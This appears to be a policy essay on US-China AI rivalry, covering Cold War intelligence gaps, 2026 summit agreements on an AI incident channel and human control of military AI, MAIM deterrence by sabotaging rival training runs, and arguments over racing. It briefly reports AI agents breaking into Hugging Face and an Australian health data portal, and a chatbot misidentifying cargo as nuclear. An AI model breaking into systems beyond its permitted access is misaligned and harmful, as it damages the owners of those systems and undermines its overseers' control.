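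John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. That August the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

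Kennedy had already sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. But ignorance is only part of the explanation, because the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellites had disproved the missile gap. The air force wanted even more, and no president wanted to look weak.

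Better information did not calm the Soviet side either. Secrecy had hidden Soviet weakness, and once American officials announced in October 1961 that they were far ahead, Khrushchev could no longer bluff. He sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for the gap. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that it had more than the United States by about 1970. Accurate information can stop the leading side from overreacting, but it may also show the weaker side how far behind it is. It helps both sides most when it comes with an agreement that limits what they can build.

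American knowledge of Chinese AI has similar gaps. Estimates of Chinese chip production, for example, differ widely. Chinese officials can test the models that American companies release but not the ones those companies keep for their own use. Because both sides have these gaps, each can imagine the worst about the other's AI.

### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026 many people in the American AI industry began to describe their situation as something like the stag hunt. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted governments to have a way to slow down together before they needed it.

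The letter gives foreign governments some evidence that Americans see racing as dangerous for the winner too, because it is public and the people who signed it know the technology well. But it does not show what the signatories' employers are doing.

Amodei took up the same idea in his September essay, writing as the head of a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Their support matters for the race inside the United States because one law there could bind them all. The November essay outlined such a law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves.

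Amodei's position on China shows why agreement among American companies is not enough. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he wrote in the September essay that "a Chinese lead in AI" would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In the model, he is someone who thinks racing is dangerous but being left behind is worse. Such a person needs either strong checks or great confidence in the rival, so Amodei limits cooperation with authoritarian governments to what democracies can verify.

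His proposals would mostly inform Americans. Evaluators inside a company could tell the US government whether the company was respecting a waiting period, but Chinese officials would have to rely on what the evaluators published and trust that they were independent. The Chinese experts Qi quoted in the Global Times would have little reason to stop suspecting that a slowdown is another way to contain China.

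### From Geneva to Washington

Governments had been discussing AI for some time before these appeals. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, traces the talks back to a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi near San Francisco in 2023. Officials met once in Geneva, on 14 May 2024, to discuss AI's risks and global governance. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed that November.

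Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced afterwards that there would be an official AI dialogue, but the United States did not at first issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In China, Fudan University (2026) was optimistic about long-term cooperation and thought the summit had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework.

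In detailed talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, nonetheless described the exchanges, which were part of the trade talks, as candid and constructive.

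Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a "communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed both steps. It added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

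Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese account of what Xi said, emphasizes equal treatment. Xi says that the two countries compete in AI but have even more scope to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He also calls for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and for humans to keep control of it. His remark about guarding against each other seems to be an objection to chip controls. Beijing wants to cooperate on safety without accepting that it should stay behind, while Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

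### What happened in November

In a speech at a dinner on 10 November, Bessent said that month's dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. At the same dinner, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship and for both sides to manage their differences, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's Phoenix TV.

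The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington extended its chip controls to remote access. They discussed AI, but accounts of what they agreed differ. On the day they met, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its risks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

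Trump went further the next day, telling journalists that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Nobody has published any such rules. The reported agreement is compatible with Trump's rejection of global rules, since two countries can make rules for themselves.

Bessent made the most concrete claim, also on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Bessent first described its scope as "any military decisions" and then as major military operations. The narrower version might allow a drone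 to pick its own target in a small skirmish, which the broader one would rule out.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session that the two governments had planned for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What each side can see, and what it cannot

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps, because AI systems have already caused incidents that another government could misread. In July about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm attacked a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American military operation. A quick message through the channel would give them another explanation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that the two sides can start without trusting each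 other, as long as they recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures.

Most of this is still missing, at least in public. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count as serious enough, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already working, but Bessent spoke in November of an agreement to establish one.

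A government can also share only the information it has. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June, but OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Australia, a US ally, learned of the breach nearly three months after it happened, and a rival may learn of a similar one even later.

A call during a crisis helps only if somebody answers it. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore stresses that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

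| Step | What each side learns | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Incidents that the other government chooses to report | Incidents that it hides or does not know about |
| Talks on testing models | How the other side says it tests models before release | Whether it ran the tests, and what unreleased models can do |
| Pledge on military AI | The other government's stated policy | How its armed forces use AI |
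| Military crisis communications | How the other side explains an event | What weapons it is developing |

Neither government learns from these steps how many chips the other has, what it is training or how much of its AI research it has automated, so the steps can do little to raise the chance of detecting a secret project. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 had the same limitation. It reduced the risk of accidental war, but both countries kept building missiles.

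Another weakness of the military pledge is that humans can be involved throughout, as it requires, and still act on a machine's mistake. This almost happened in an incident that CCTV describes, citing an American report. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot, which wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The navy was preparing to board the ship when an officer looked into the intelligence report and discovered that it came partly from AI.

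Even so, the steps may help in the stag-hunt version of the problem, where a government needs evidence that its rival would also like to stop. Repeated talks among the same officials can provide some, though this evidence is weakest when the rival has reason to pretend. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher whom Lim and Kok also quote, expects little change in the competition because companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage.

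On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could supply the checks that the talks between Washington and Beijing lack. But overseers would need access to American data centres, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres spoke. Harack and colleagues also allow much more than a year for developing checks on data centres.

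### Dominance by one state

If nobody can check an agreement, the race may continue until someone wins it, an outcome Emery-Xu and colleagues consider quite possible. Winning would in one sense solve the problem of checking, since a state far enough ahead would not need its rivals' promises. It could forbid dangerous projects abroad and slow its own work without fear of being overtaken.

The period just before one country gained permanent control would be dangerous, because its rival would have little to lose by acting first. This motive grows stronger as the leader seems closer to winning. The leader may also overestimate its lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The American monopoly did not give Washington control of events even while it lasted, since Moscow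 still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Advanced AI might be easier to use against a rival than atomic bombs were, for example by disabling the rival's networks without killing anybody, but no one has tested this.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also stop each other by force or the threat of it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would not make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project.

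The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin with espionage and might then covertly damage a training run, for example by interfering with a data centre's software or cooling. If that failed, the rival could attack power stations or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have most of these abilities. They recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation, so that a covert attack does not turn into a war, and build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to combine deterrence with tighter control of chips, to keep AI weapons from terrorists, and investment in their own AI industries.

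The arrangement is attractive because it needs no treaty or trust, but a rival still has to detect cheating before it can respond with sabotage. Suppose that racing alone is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 3, and being caught and sabotaged is worth −2. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of timely discovery and successful sabotage exceeds 7/12, or about 58 percent. The threshold was 78 percent when the only response to cheating was to join the race. Detection can therefore be less reliable when the response is harsher.

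Jason Ross Arnold makes this the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies could miss a breakthrough that came from a new method instead of a larger data centre, or they could mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Defenders can answer that such a project would probably need enormous sites and many people, and that AI companies are easier to spy on than nuclear laboratories. This answer is fairly convincing for today's largest training runs, but it becomes less convincing as algorithms improve and governments tighten security, which they would have good reason to do once their rivals had threatened sabotage.

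Sabotage also takes more detailed knowledge than an inspection. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Its designers had to know which industrial controllers the plant used and how its machines were arranged. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires clearer and earlier red lines, because states might not recognise a bid for superintelligence until it was too late. Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger because nobody could overlook a nuclear attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that states could rely on sabotage, and warned that threatening it could increase the danger of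 war.

Mistakes would also do more harm under MAIM. In the model, the worst immediate result of a false alarm by inspectors is a return to the race, whereas a government that relies on sabotage would respond to a false alarm by attacking a nuclear power that was doing nothing wrong. Inspections would make that error less likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues support more transparency between rivals. MAIM is therefore better as a way to enforce an agreement with checks than as a substitute for one. MIRI's draft treaty uses it in roughly this way, by allowing members to attack forbidden projects.

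### Whether there is a race at all

Some researchers think the greater danger is the assumption that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could start one. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives this view some support, since it mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services, with a target of 90 percent adoption of certain applications by 2030.

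One precedent is the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Nazi Germany. By 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and the German programme stayed small. American investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, and the Manhattan Project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left around that time, because he had seen the German threat as the only justification for the project.

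The evidence on China is mixed, however. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have described AI at or beyond human level as a goal. A country that wants AI for economic uses also needs better models and more chips, and from outside this looks the same as preparing for a race. George Chen, a consultant whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says Chinese officials blame the American "zero-sum" attitude for the rivalry. But Chinese officials have also objected to measures that would stop China from catching up.

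If the doubters are right that China is not racing for superintelligence, checking is more valuable, because reliable information would remove much of the American reason to hurry. China would gain from providing it, as the Soviet Union would have gained in 1958 if it had wanted Americans to know how few missiles it had. But Beijing may not want Washington to have an accurate picture, since a country that is behind may prefer to look stronger than it is.

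### The case for winning

Other people accept that there is a race and think that winning it is safer than relying on a bad agreement. The model supports this view under some conditions, because an agreement with poor checks can leave the side that keeps it worse off than having no agreement. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 and Washington has only a 20 percent chance of catching a violation in time. China could then expect 8.2 from cheating, against 3 from compliance. If China cheated, the United States could expect only 0.2, less than the 1 it would get from an open race.

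Differences between the two political systems strengthen this argument. American AI employees publish open letters and talk to journalists, and their companies answer to courts and shareholders. China could therefore probably discover a secret American violation more easily than the United States could discover a Chinese one, so an agreement that relied on leaks would constrain the United States more than China.

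Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a clear American lead would also allow more time for safety, as Forethought hopes a joint project would. Bessent makes a similar argument in public, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insists that the military pledge is unrelated to the competition.

This case is much weaker if the winner may lose control of its AI. Racing alone is then worth only 2, so an agreement with the same poor checks is better than a race as long as China is more than 40 percent likely to comply. People who disagree about whether to race often disagree more about how controllable the technology is than about China.

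Winning also requires information about the rival. The leading country can pause for safety only as long as it is sure of staying ahead. If the United States is six months ahead but knows only that its lead is between two and twelve months, it can spend only two months on testing without risking its lead.
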